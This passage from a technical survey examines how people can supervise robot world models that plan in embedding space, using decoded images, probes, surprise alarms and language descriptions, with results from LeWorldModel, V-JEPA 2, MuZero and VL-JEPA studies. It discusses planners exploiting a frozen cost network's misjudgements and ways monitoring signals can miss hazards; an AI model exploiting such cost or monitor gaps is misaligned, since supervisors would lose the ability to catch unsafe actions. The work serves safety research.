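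Even if the embedding contains everything relevant, someone still has to write the cost function. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers this an unsolved problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he imagines designers who train a network on labelled video to score how well people are doing, then freeze it as an intrinsic cost. Because the planner searches for whatever scores best, it tends to find situations that the network misjudges.

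A reader objected that LeCun's cost terms receive embeddings, not video. Byrnes replied that this could make labelling harder, because people would have to judge vectors they can't interpret. He also asked how a fixed cost could keep working if the embeddings change as the world model learns. For example, if further training rotated the embeddings, a cost term fitted to the old ones would respond to the wrong directions. Another commenter answered that the world model could learn very slowly, or only between versions.

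In LeCun's design, a separate module, the *configurator*, sets the weights $u_i$ for each task. If it can set a safety term's weight close to zero, that term has almost no effect, even though the term itself is immutable.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by translating predictions into physical quantities before checking them. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues did this for simulated parking in *JEPA-Shield* (2026). They froze a LeWorldModel and trained two networks on top of it, both with outputs a person can read. One converts predicted embeddings into the vehicle's future positions and angles, and the other draws a map of unsafe areas from the current image.

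The program also allows for errors in the predicted motion. On each held-out recording, it measures the largest error over the plan, scaled by the typical error for that step. With 99 recordings and a target of 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest of these values to widen every predicted position. It accepts a plan only if the whole widened path is safe and leaves room for an emergency stop. For a truck with a trailer, this raised parking success from 60.4% to 82.3% and cut the rate of unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero.

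The 90% coverage holds for a new plan that resembles the held-out ones, but not for all the candidates at once. Because the planner picks one candidate out of many, it may favour those whose errors make them look safe, which is a mild form of the problem Byrnes describes. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still, and the wider path doesn't protect against obstacles missing from the map.

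### Would pictures be a better check?

Supporters of embedding prediction can reply that a decoder's pictures may not show what drives the robot's behaviour. Dreamer's policy reads the compact state, not the image, and the decoder is a separate network that may draw on different parts of that state. In the wax experiment, for example, the camera-only model predicted the visual changes well when the robot lifted the pan, but it wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat. A supervisor watching the predicted video would have found nothing wrong with it.

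Generated video has errors of its own. Wang and colleagues list objects that appear or disappear without cause and shapes that drift over long rollouts. If a glass vanishes from a decoded image, the supervisor can't tell from the image alone whether the predictor lost it or the decoder failed to draw it.

There are also too many pictures for a person to check them all. The search in the block example makes 15,000 predictions per decision, and looking at each for one second would take more than four hours. A person could check the five images of the winning plan, but not if the robot plans again every second. This estimate comes from arithmetic rather than a study of human supervisors, but it suggests that pictures are more useful for spot checks and for investigating accidents than for approving each movement.

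A program can check all 15,000 predictions, and a compact embedding may suit it better than an image. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text. People might then have much less to interpret, because they might not need to understand the inner workings of the predictor or the planner.

Probes can also look more reliable than they are. In the wax experiment, a probe on the ordinary camera's embedding correctly classified 87% of moments as safe or unsafe. But the wax was safe most of the time. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% from guessing.

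No set of probes can fully replace a decoded image, because each probe measures only what its designers chose to measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the block. If a child's hand is resting on the table and the embedding registers it, a decoded image can show the hand to a supervisor even if nobody thought to train a probe for hands.

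## How much can decoders and probes recover?

Researchers train a second network, either a post-hoc decoder or a probe, on the finished model's embeddings to find out whether they encode a detail such as the child's hand.

### How researchers train the two tools

Take the block-pushing arm again. A researcher runs the frozen encoder on, say, 10,000 recorded images $o_i$ and stores the embeddings $z_i = E(o_i)$. The decoder $D$ learns to turn each embedding back into its image. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that compute a quantity $y_i$, such as the block's distance from the table's left edge:

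$$\min_D \sum_i \lVert D(z_i) - o_i\rVert^2, \qquad \min_{w,\,b}\, \sum_i \big(w^\top z_i + b - y_i\big)^2$$

The decoder needs no labels, but the probe needs the true value of $y_i$ for every image, which is easy to get from a simulator but laborious to measure on a real table. A nonlinear probe replaces $w^\top z + b$ with a small network. The researcher tests both the decoder and the probe on images they weren't trained on.

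If the probe locates the block accurately in new images, the embedding contains the block's position, but the planner may not use it. In an invented example, moving the block by 1 cm shifts the embedding by 0.01, while moving the arm by 1 cm shifts it by 0.2 in another direction. A linear probe can read both positions exactly, because it can multiply the small shift by 100. But the planner scores plans by squared distance to the goal embedding. A block 10 cm from its target adds 0.01 to that squared distance, while an arm only 1 cm from its target adds 0.04.

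A world model's embeddings can decode into good images even when planning with the model fails. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on LeWorldModel's frozen embeddings in three simulated environments, and the reconstructions became more accurate as training continued. But when the goal in Two-Room was 35 steps away, the planner reached it in only 20% of trials with LeWorldModel, compared with 100% with DINO-WM. At 75 steps or more, it never reached the goal with LeWorldModel. The predictor may be partly responsible, but the reconstructions did not indicate that planning would fail.

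### What LeWorldModel's 192 numbers contain

Maes and colleagues trained a post-hoc decoder for LeWorldModel that produces about 150,000 pixel values from one vector of 192 numbers. It divides the picture into 196 patches and computes each patch from the same vector.

They also decoded rollouts, in which the model received three real frames and then predicted the rest from the actions alone. On Push-T, the decoded images closely followed the real movement of the agent and the block. In the 3D cube task, the decoded images kept the layout of the scene and the cube's movement, but in longer rollouts they lost finer details, such as the angle of the gripper.

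The probe results put numbers on this. The table gives the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true values on Push-T:

| Quantity | Probe | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | Linear | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Agent position | Nonlinear | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Block position | Linear | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Block position | Nonlinear | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
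| Block angle | Linear | 0.979 | 0.745 | 0.902 |
| Block angle | Nonlinear | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.990 |

Squaring a probe's correlation gives the share of the variance it explains. For the block angle in LeWorldModel, the linear probe leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained and the nonlinear probe about 2%. The embedding therefore contains almost all the information about the angle, but not as a weighted sum of its entries.

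On the cube task, the nonlinear probe recovered the cube's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's embeddings (0.999) but recovered little of its rotation (0.164). It did only somewhat better on rotation with DINO-WM's embeddings (0.304). As reported earlier, the gripper's rotation was also nearly unrecoverable from LeWorldModel's embeddings, which fits the decoded images.

A probe with a high correlation can still be inaccurate, because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. The linear probe for agent position in DINO-WM has a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888, while always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

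A probe can also exploit regularities in the data. On the cube task, a nonlinear probe estimated the speed of the arm's joints from DINOv2 embeddings with a correlation of 0.852, although a single frame doesn't show speed. A scripted controller produced the recordings, so the arm probably tended to move similarly whenever it was in a similar position. If so, the probe could infer speed from position, but it would fail with a controller that moved the arm differently.

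Training LeWorldModel with a decoder from the start might have kept the missing details, but when Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that the loss makes the encoder keep visual detail that control doesn't need. A decoder trained afterward doesn't lower performance because it leaves the model unchanged.

### An alarm that needs no pictures

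A program can also check a prediction in embedding space by measuring the gap between the predicted and the real embedding, which Maes and colleagues call *surprise*. They made recordings in Two-Room, Push-T and the cube task, and altered some of them halfway through so that either an object suddenly changed colour or objects made physically impossible jumps to random places. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments. It rose less after the colour changes, and not significantly.

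PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both kinds of change in Two-Room and Push-T, but neither reacted reliably to either kind in the cube task. Of the three models, only LeWorldModel detected the jumping cube.

Maes and colleagues take the weak response to colour as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. That is useful when colour is irrelevant, but it is a fault when the object is a warning lamp that turns red, because surprise can't register a change that the encoder ignores. Surprise also rises only after the event, so it can be used to stop a robot whose predictions no longer match what it observes, but not to reject a bad plan in advance.

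### MuZero without a matching loss

LeWorldModel's training pulls each predicted embedding towards the encoder's embedding of the next frame, so a decoder trained on encoded frames has a fair chance of also working on predicted embeddings. MuZero's original loss has no term that pulls predicted embeddings towards encoded ones.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. They used embeddings of only four numbers, so they could plot nearly the whole embedding space in three dimensions. The encoder had largely recovered the car's position and speed, although it wasn't trained to, and it placed situations of similar value close together.

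De Vries and colleagues then compared two paths through this space for the same drive. The encoder produced one from the real observations, and the predictor produced the other from the first embedding and the actions alone. The predicted path ran through a completely different region, and they saw this repeatedly in other runs. A decoder trained only on MuZero's encoded observations would therefore be working from predicted embeddings unlike any in its training, and its pictures could be wrong even where the predicted values were right. One remedy they tested penalizes the distance between the two paths, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss.

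Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. Their results therefore describe a MuZero that is easier to decode than one trained without a decoder. For the Atari games, they also added a consistency loss. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength.

The decoded images got worse with distance and unfamiliarity:

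- *Current position.* In situations like those in recent training, the decoder drew the stones on the board correctly. In Atari it got most outlines right, but the ball in Breakout was missing and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred.
- *Unfamiliar situations.* On games from the start of training, which the final model no longer played, blurry stones appeared where there were none, and bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong became blurred or disappeared.
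- *Further ahead.* The boards stayed accurate for a few predicted moves and were blurred after 20. The Atari images deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects. Training had covered only five steps, and beyond that the Atari predictions drifted away from the real game.

Embeddings can contain information that a decoder leaves out, as with the missing ball in Breakout. The agent chose its moves from these embeddings and averaged 359 points, more than ten times the human reference score. The embeddings must therefore contain enough information about the ball for the agent to return it. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out hardly raises the decoder's loss. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's loss more weight, the Breakout images became much more accurate, but the agent's score showed no clear trend.

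A poor decoded image also doesn't necessarily lead to a poor decision. Guei and colleagues decoded part of a MuZero search tree in Gomoku. The search isn't given the rules, so it tried placing stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred. Yet when White completed a row of five after Black had already won, the predicted value still favoured Black. In general, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

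Averaging explains some of this resilience. The search scores a move by the average value of many predicted positions, and in Go the errors in these values partly cancelled out. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the agent played worse once the search grew to thousands of predictions per move.

### Pictures from large video encoders

Researchers have also trained decoders for V-JEPA 2 and its successor, whose embeddings contain far more numbers. Assran and colleagues trained one on the frozen encoder's embeddings and then applied it, unchanged, to the predictions of V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that receives a robot's actions. The advantage of this order is that the decoder never trains on predicted embeddings, so, unlike TD-MPC2's reward network, it can't learn to correct the predictor's mistakes.

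The choice of loss affects what a viewer sees where the embedding is ambiguous. As in the cracked cup example, squared error produces a faint average and absolute error produces the median. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) uses squared error for its V-JEPA 2 decoder, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses absolute error. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) adds a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features another network extracts and tends to give sharper results.

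These decoders can be large. The one in the cross-embodiment study has 154 million weights, while the predictor has 94 million. The designers first trained the decoder on the Droid robot recordings, so it may have learned what robot arms and tables usually look like. A clear picture of a gripper is therefore weak evidence that the embedding specified every part of it.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion decoder that generates compressed video guided by V-JEPA 2.1 embeddings. The encoder processes only one frame in four, and the decoder generates the three frames in between, so it can turn a world model's five predicted embeddings per second into smooth video at 20 frames per second.

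Three quarters of the frames in that film have no embedding of their own. If the gripper brushes a glass between two encoded frames, the film may show a movement typical of the decoder's training data instead of anything the world model predicted. Zholus and colleagues use the decoder only for visualisation, and the planner never receives its output.

One study trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights and decoded their rollouts with the same decoder. The larger models' rollouts followed the real video for longer and preserved more detail of objects and contacts. This comparison is more informative than any single decoded video because the encoder and decoder were the same each time, so the improvement must come from the predictors.

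A decoder can also show a planner's goals. Barbeau and colleagues built LAGO, a system that turns a written instruction, such as "Close the drawer", into a series of goal embeddings leading from the present scene to the finished task. In the decoded examples, the goals form a plausible sequence of intermediate scenes. A supervisor could use such pictures to catch a misunderstood instruction before the robot moves. But the pictures show the intended steps, not the consequences of the chosen actions, which are predicted separately.

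### Turning embeddings into symbols

Liu objects to all such decoders because of the attribution problem described earlier. His alternative is to sort V-JEPA 2's embeddings into a few categories without labels, so that the sorting network cannot add its own information about actions or objects.

V-JEPA 2 turns each clip into 1,568 patch embeddings. A small network compresses each embedding to 256 numbers and assigns it to the nearest of eight learned vectors, which serve as symbols. The most common symbol among the patches stands for the whole clip. Liu compared pairs of actions chosen to differ in one physical respect, such as archery and bowling, which were chosen to differ in grip angle.

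The same symbol was the most common one for every action, covering nearly all archery clips, about 90% of bowling clips and about 70% of marching clips. If archery and bowling clips are equally common, someone who knows only the symbol can correctly pick between them 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For archery and marching, the figure is 65%.

Liu also reports that the symbols carry 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. These values match the published percentages only if they are in nats, which use the natural logarithm. Converted to bits, they are about 0.05 to 0.17, compared with the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common actions apart perfectly.

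The differences may not be real. Liu reports very small p-values but concedes that they assume the patches of one clip are independent observations. With only nine or ten clips per action, the difference between archery and bowling depends on a single clip. If each clip counts once, none of the three comparisons is statistically significant. The paired actions also differ in background, since archers are usually outdoors and bowlers in a bowling alley.

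Liu interprets the shared symbol as evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents the physics these actions have in common, and adds that eight symbols may be too few. The second explanation seems more likely to matter here, because a trained classifier recognises actions from V-JEPA 2's embeddings with high accuracy. The embeddings therefore contain information that the symbols lose. Liu's method reduces the attribution problem, but so far it does this by discarding almost everything a supervisor would want to know.

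### Testing whether a decoded future is faithful

A decoded picture is useful for supervision only if it reflects what the model predicts and what the planner acts on. Researchers have run some of the tests that could show whether it does.

The simplest check is to decode predicted embeddings as well as encoded ones. A decoder that reconstructs the current frame perfectly may still fail on predictions, as MuZero's separate paths for encoded and predicted embeddings suggest. Maes et al., Assran et al., Zholus et al. and Guei et al. all decoded predictions. Barbeau et al. decoded only encoded frames from LeWorldModel, which may be why the results looked good even though the planner failed.

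A decoded prediction also has to match what happens next. Guei and colleagues measured the mismatch as pixel error over 500 recent and 500 early games. Maes and Zholus and their colleagues compared decoded rollouts with the real frames by eye. A supervisor would need a count of specific mistakes, such as how often the decoded video shows the gripper holding an object that the real robot has dropped.

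Zholus and colleagues measured RoboJEPA's prediction error in embedding space over nine steps. Models with lower errors generally planned better. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no such relationship in TD-MPC2, probably because TD-MPC2 has reward and value networks that can compensate for a bad prediction, and RoboJEPA has no such networks. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, however, the relationship in RoboJEPA became clear only after Zholus and colleagues trained the models on ten-step rollouts instead of two-step ones.

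Neither test shows that the planner uses what the picture shows. For that, a researcher has to change the embedding and see whether the plan changes. With a linear probe for the block's position, this edit raises the probe's reading by exactly $\delta$ centimetres:

$$z' = z + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If the planner then sends the arm to the block's new position, the planner uses this part of the embedding. If it sends the arm to the old position, the probe has found information that the planner ignores. The edited vector might not correspond to any real scene, so the researcher should also move the real block, encode a new photograph, and compare the two plans. An edit of the same length in a random direction would show whether any disturbance changes the plan.

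The LeWorldModel and MuZero studies don't change individual facts within an embedding. Barbeau and colleagues came closest, by replacing whole goal embeddings. In a grid world called Kingdom, they swapped LAGO's predicted goals for embeddings of correct intermediate scenes. When the target was 14 steps away, success rose from 39% to 76%. The planner evidently depends on these embeddings, and at that distance the predicted ones were often wrong.

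Rare events are the hardest to cover. The impossible Gomoku positions, the early games and the teleported objects were unfamiliar to the models, but none of them resembles a small, real hazard such as the cracked cup. A researcher could test that case without a robot by photographing 100 intact cups and 100 cracked ones, decoding the embedding of each photograph, and asking people to sort the decoded pictures into intact and cracked. If they sorted no better than chance, the pictures would be useless for spotting cracks, however realistic they looked. A probe trained on the same embeddings could then help show whether the encoder had dropped the crack or the decoder had failed to draw it.

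## Can a language model put joint-embedding video latents into words?

A language model can use V-JEPA 2's embeddings to answer questions about a video, and in 2025 one did so about as well as any model of its size. But nearly all such systems describe frames that a camera has already recorded. A person supervising a robot arm also needs a description of what the world model predicts, such as "the arm will knock over the glass", before the arm moves.

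### Feeding video embeddings to a language model

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it, so it can also accept vectors from another source. A small network called a *projector* converts video embeddings into vectors of the size the language model expects. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the embeddings of a video's patches, $W$ the projector, $q$ the question, and $y_j$ the $j$-th piece of the correct answer. The loss is then

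$$L = -\sum_j \ln p\big(y_j \mid W(v_1), \dots, W(v_n),\, q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big).$$

Assran and colleagues trained a system of this kind in three stages:

1. Only the projector learns, from images with captions.
2. The language model learns too, mainly from questions about images.
3. Training continues on captions and questions about videos.

V-JEPA 2 is an unusual encoder for putting video into words because it learned without any text. Most such systems use encoders that learned from captioned images and process each video frame separately.

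To compare four encoders fairly, the team froze each one and attached it to the same language model, Qwen2 with 7 billion weights. They used the same 18 million image-text and video-text pairs each time.

| Encoder | Learned from | PerceptionTest | TempCompass | MVP | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 67.1 | 62.3 | 22.4 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 72.4 | 66.8 | 26.2 | 48.1 |
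| Perception Encoder | Images with captions | 72.3 | 67.0 | 26.7 | 49.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly video | 72.0 | 69.2 | 31.1 | 52.3 |

PerceptionTest covers memory, physics and other skills, and TempCompass covers how things change over time. MVP is the most informative test here because it limits what a model can gain by guessing. Each question is paired with two nearly identical videos that have opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A language model that ignored the video would give the same answer twice and score zero, while random guessing would score 25%. V-JEPA 2 has the best score in the table, 31.1%, which is not far above random guessing.

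Training the encoder along with the language model raised V-JEPA 2's average from 52.3 to 54.4. This has a drawback for a supervisor, because the language model then describes the embeddings of a modified encoder, while V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans robot movements, still uses the original one.

In a larger run, Assran and colleagues used 88.5 million pairs and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. The system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, 76.9 on TempCompass and 44.5 on MVP. PerceptionLM, a system of the same size with a similar training recipe but a different encoder, scored 82.7, 72.7 and 39.7 on these tests, but it did better than V-JEPA 2 on two of the seven in the full set. Only the 84.0 came after extra training on PerceptionTest's training questions.

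These results show that a language model can extract a lot from embeddings learned without text. But the results don't involve V-JEPA 2's predictor, because the language model receives only embeddings of real frames.

The kitchen-video test described earlier comes closest to describing a prediction, because its classifier works partly from a predicted embedding. In one example, the classifier's first guess, "wash sink", was correct, and its other guesses included "turn on water". But it can only choose from a fixed list of 3,568 actions, and its success rate falls from 39.7% at one second ahead to 8.2% at ten seconds.

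### Predicting the embedding of a sentence

Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *VL-JEPA*, built a model that predicts the embedding of an answer instead of its words. It has four parts:

- A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder with about 300 million weights embeds the video.
- A predictor, which starts as the last eight layers of a small Llama model, receives these embeddings and a written question. It predicts an embedding of 1,536 numbers.
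- A text encoder embeds the correct answer, which gives the predictor its target.
- A text decoder turns a predicted embedding into words. The main training doesn't involve it, and afterwards the system runs it only when someone needs text.

Chen and colleagues argue that predicting text embeddings is easier to learn than predicting words. If someone asks what will happen when a light switch goes down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct, but they share no words. A model that predicts words has to learn each phrasing separately. A text encoder can give both answers similar embeddings, so the predictor has roughly one target. The text encoder is also trained, so it could collapse. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss described earlier, prevents this.

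VL-JEPA's predictor usually predicts a description of the video it has just received. The model doesn't take a robot's action as input, so it isn't a world model in the sense used so far.

To test the argument, the researchers trained VL-JEPA and an ordinary word-predicting model on the same data with the same frozen encoder (Perception Encoder, not V-JEPA 2). They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people. After 500,000 training examples, the two models scored about the same. After 15 million, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 and the other model 7.1. In video classification, VL-JEPA's top five labels included the right one 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the other model.

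The two models differed in more than the training objective, which Chen and colleagues describe as the only difference. VL-JEPA's predictor had half a billion weights, half as many as the other model's language network. VL-JEPA also learned to match sentence embeddings from an existing text model, so some of its advantage may come from that model's earlier training.

The separate decoder saves computation on long videos. VL-JEPA produces a continuous stream of embeddings, and a program can divide the stream into stretches where the embeddings change little and decode one from each. On 218 videos of people doing practical tasks, decoding this way about once every 2.85 seconds gave captions as good as decoding every second. The program divided each video after processing all of it, which a live system couldn't do. A supervisor reading the captions might also miss a glass starting to tip, because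 the program may not produce any text about it if the embedding hardly changes.

VL-JEPA's results on questions about images are mixed. It picks from a list of possible answers, choosing the one whose embedding is nearest to the embedding it predicted.

| Test | What it measures | VL-JEPA | Best model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Reasoning about a scene | 61.5% | 66.6% |
| TallyQA | Counting objects | 69.9% | 76.8% |
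| POPE | Whether an object is present | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| POPEv2 | Whether an object is present | 86.3% | 91.3% |

The model has 1.6 billion weights. Many of the models it beat are much larger, but some are older. It was wrong about one time in seven on both tests of whether an object is present.

A test of the text encoder alone suggests where such a system would make mistakes. Each test item has two descriptions that mean the same thing and a third with similar wording but a different meaning. The encoder passes if the first two have the most similar embeddings, which would happen a third of the time by chance. On items about spatial relations, VL-JEPA passed 35.9% of the time before fine-tuning on questions and 34.2% after. On items that swap two objects, it passed 42.0% of the time before and 29.8% after. The other encoders in the comparison did no better overall. So "the glass is left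 of the block" and "the glass is right of the block" may have almost the same embedding, even though a robot's supervisor needs to distinguish them.

### Using language to set goals or guide predictions

V-JEPA 2-AC needs a photograph of the goal, and Assran and colleagues list written goals as future work. LAGO, the system from Barbeau and colleagues mentioned earlier, accepts written goals. Its predictor can take an action and predict the next embedding, or take an instruction and a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and predict the embedding of the scene when that fraction of the remaining task is complete.

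The training examples for the second use are demonstrations with instructions but no recorded actions. If a demonstration has 21 frames and the predictor starts from the first, the target for $\rho = 0.5$ is the embedding of the eleventh. To plan, LAGO predicts five goals $g_1, \dots, g_5$, for $\rho = 0.2, 0.4, \dots, 1$, and searches for actions that minimise roughly

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \min_{h}\, \lVert \hat z_{t+h} - g_k \rVert^2.$$

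The minimum means that a plan has to pass close to each goal only once. LAGO also predicts new goals after each planning step.

In the grid world Kingdom, where stepping into water ends the attempt, LAGO reached targets ten steps away in 84% of trials. A policy that imitates the demonstrations succeeded in 30%, and DINO-WM, given a picture of the goal, succeeded in 10%. The main benefit comes from intermediate goals rather than from language itself. LAGO failed every time when it had only one goal, and DINO-WM reached 88% when the researchers gave it correct intermediate goals.

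Barbeau and colleagues also tried using existing vision-language models to score plans against the instruction. These models received images of each plan's actual outcome, so they didn't depend on a world model's predictions. Even so, the best one succeeded in 53% of Kingdom trials with targets six steps away, compared with 97% for LAGO. Weak handling of spatial relations may again be part of the problem, because Kingdom's instructions include some such as "reach the left of the dragon".

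LAGO is also sensitive to wording. On a set of robot tasks, its predicted final embedding matched the right task for every original instruction, but for only 79% of reworded ones. For the rewordings that differed most from the originals, such as "take the dark bowl and lower it onto the flat dish" instead of "put the black bowl on the plate", the figure was 57%. Training on an additional 310,000 video clips with instructions raised these figures to 90% and 76%, and a larger model reached 95% and 87%.

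Language models can also guide the predictions themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkJEPA*, run a vision-language model on a few frames spread across the observed video. They don't use the text it would write. Instead, a small network turns its internal activations into numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that rescale and shift the values $z$ in each layer of a V-JEPA predictor:

$$z \;\rightarrow\; \gamma \odot z + \beta$$

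The result is still an embedding. On videos of people using their hands, this guidance reduced the average error in predicted hand positions from 0.071 to 0.061, but the embeddings were hardly more accurate. Their average distance from the real ones was 74.2 without guidance, and the paper gives both 74.0 and 74.7 with it. On a second set of videos, the distance fell from 89.2 to 79.7. In a test of whether two objects would touch, accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 75.4%.

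Guidance from only some of the language model's layers gave an error of 0.128 in hand predictions, much worse than with no guidance. Several quite different partial versions had almost exactly the same error, so a problem in training those runs may have caused it. On its own, the vision-language model predicted the movement of a left hand that wasn't in the video.

*VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses embedding prediction mainly to train a robot policy. A vision-language model receives the current image and an instruction, and produces vectors that describe the coming change. A predictor must use these vectors to predict V-JEPA 2's embeddings of later frames. The vision-language model never receives those frames, so it can't copy the future into its vectors. This training doesn't require robot actions, so it can include 220,000 videos of people handling objects. A separate network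 then learns to produce robot movements. On the LIBERO benchmark, the policy succeeded in 97.2% of trials, or 96.1% when trained without the human videos. The best earlier policy in the comparison reached 97.1%, so the improvement on this benchmark is small.

Newer policies use predicted embeddings more directly. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) predicts future embeddings from the instruction and recent images, then computes the robot's actions partly from them. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) trains one shared network to predict changes in V-JEPA's embeddings and to generate actions. All these systems accept words as input, but they output embeddings or movements.

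### Do text and vision embeddings match without paired training?

A translation from embeddings to words would be easier to trust if it needed very little training, because a small translator can add little information that wasn't in the embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that under ideal conditions a single rotation is enough.

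Suppose one JEPA trains only on pairs of photographs, and another only on pairs of captions. If both sets of pairs connect the same situations in the same proportions, the two models face the same training problem in different coordinates. For any situation $s$, their embeddings then satisfy

$$E_{\text{text}}(\text{caption of } s) = Q\,E_{\text{image}}(\text{photograph of } s),$$

where $Q$ is one rotation or reflection for all situations. The proof assumes that each caption and photograph fully determines its situation, and that the best embedding is unique up to rotation. For embeddings of $k$ numbers, $k$ suitable photograph-caption pairs are enough to find $Q$.

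The choice of training pairs matters a great deal. Two captions of one scene share only the scene, so the text encoder learns about the scene. Two parts of one caption also share the writer's choice of words, and the encoder may use some of its dimensions for that. Balestriero and LeCun prove a lower limit on the resulting mismatch:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q E_{\text{image}} - E_{\text{text}} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2k(1-\rho)$$

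Here $\rho$ is the share of the embedding that the scene explains, taken from the encoder with the lower share. If an image embedding has 100 dimensions and ten of them encode the camera's viewpoint, which captions don't mention, the error is at least 20. Two unrelated embeddings would have an error of 200.

The experiments support the theory. A text JEPA with 109 million weights matched DINOv2's image embeddings better than language models with up to 72 billion weights. The researchers also built a captioning system by joining frozen image encoders to a language model that had trained only on text. The only part they fitted on image-caption pairs was a linear map with 1.9 million free parameters. Its CIDEr score was 0.838 on COCO, a standard set of photographs. (That is 83.8 on the scale used for VL-JEPA above, but the tests differ too much to compare.)

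They could even find a rotation without any pairs, from the shapes of the two sets of embeddings. With this rotation, the correct class was among the top five of 100 for 64% of images. The language models tested earlier reached at most 56%, and guessing would reach 5%.

The language model that turns a simple linear map's output into a sentence can still describe a crack that isn't in the cup, even though the map itself can't introduce one. The theorem also doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, such as V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. Some of what a robot needs to track has no counterpart in captions. Balestriero and LeCun give the camera's viewpoint as an example, and the exact distance between a gripper and a glass is probably another.

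### Describing what a planned action will do

Descriptions of the present scene are useful to a supervisor mainly for checking what the encoder registers. If there is a glass on the table and the system says there isn't, the supervisor has reason to stop the robot. But the supervisor can't tell from a correct answer whether the planned movement will hit the glass.

| System | What the language part receives | Output |
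|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 with a language model | Embeddings of real frames, a question | Text about the recorded video |
| VL-JEPA | Embeddings of real frames, a question | A text embedding, decoded when needed |
| LAGO | An instruction | Goal embeddings |
| ThinkJEPA | Real frames | Adjustments to a predictor |
| VLA-JEPA | The current image, an instruction | Robot movements |

VL-JEPA can forecast to some extent. After further training, it predicted the next step of a practical task correctly 56.2% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the best earlier system. It also identified, with 65.7% accuracy, which of four video clips showed the action that led from one image to another. But the first test is about predicting what a person is likely to do, and the second is about working backwards from a known result. Neither test measures whether the model can predict what will happen if a robot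 carries out a particular plan.

*Grounded World Model* (2026) comes closer. It trains a predictor in the embedding space of a frozen encoder that already matches video to text. The predictor takes the current frame and a candidate plan, rendered as images of the robot alone, and outputs the embedding of the video that should follow. The planner can compare this embedding with a written goal. A supervisor could use the same comparison as an alarm, by checking each plan's predicted embedding against sentences such as "the glass falls over". This would work only for hazards that someone has listed, and only if the embeddings reliably separate a falling glass from a falling block.

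FOREWARN, a robot system described in *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), puts a world model's predictions into words. The world model predicts the future states that each of several candidate plans would lead to. A vision-language model, fine-tuned to interpret these states, describes each outcome in text and uses the descriptions to choose the best plan for the robot. But FOREWARN predates V-JEPA 2 and trains its own world model, so it doesn't show that the same approach works with V-JEPA's embeddings.

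Connecting V-JEPA 2-AC to the language model that scored 84.0 would take new training. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, as 256 vectors. The language model was trained on clips at a higher resolution, with 288 vectors per frame, and never received a predicted embedding during training.

If a team trains the projector on predicted embeddings paired with descriptions of what really happened, the language model could learn to correct the predictor's mistakes, as TD-MPC2's reward network can. The text would then be a better forecast, but the supervisor could no longer use it to see what the planner is relying on. Training only on embeddings of real frames avoids this, though the text may be worse when the predicted embeddings are unlike any in the training data.

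### Does the text come from the embedding or the prompt?

As with decoded images, a plausible description may come from the language model's own expectations instead of the embedding. Suppose the arm knocks the glass over in one push out of ten. (The numbers here are invented.) For an embedding $z$ and a prompt $q$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{falls} \mid z, q)}{P(\text{stands} \mid z, q)} = \frac{P(\text{falls} \mid q)}{P(\text{stands} \mid q)} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{falls}, q)}{P(z \mid \text{stands}, q)}.$$

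The first factor on the right is 1/9. If the embedding doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, the second factor is 1, and the language model does best by always writing that the glass stays standing. It is then right 90% of the time and never gives a warning.

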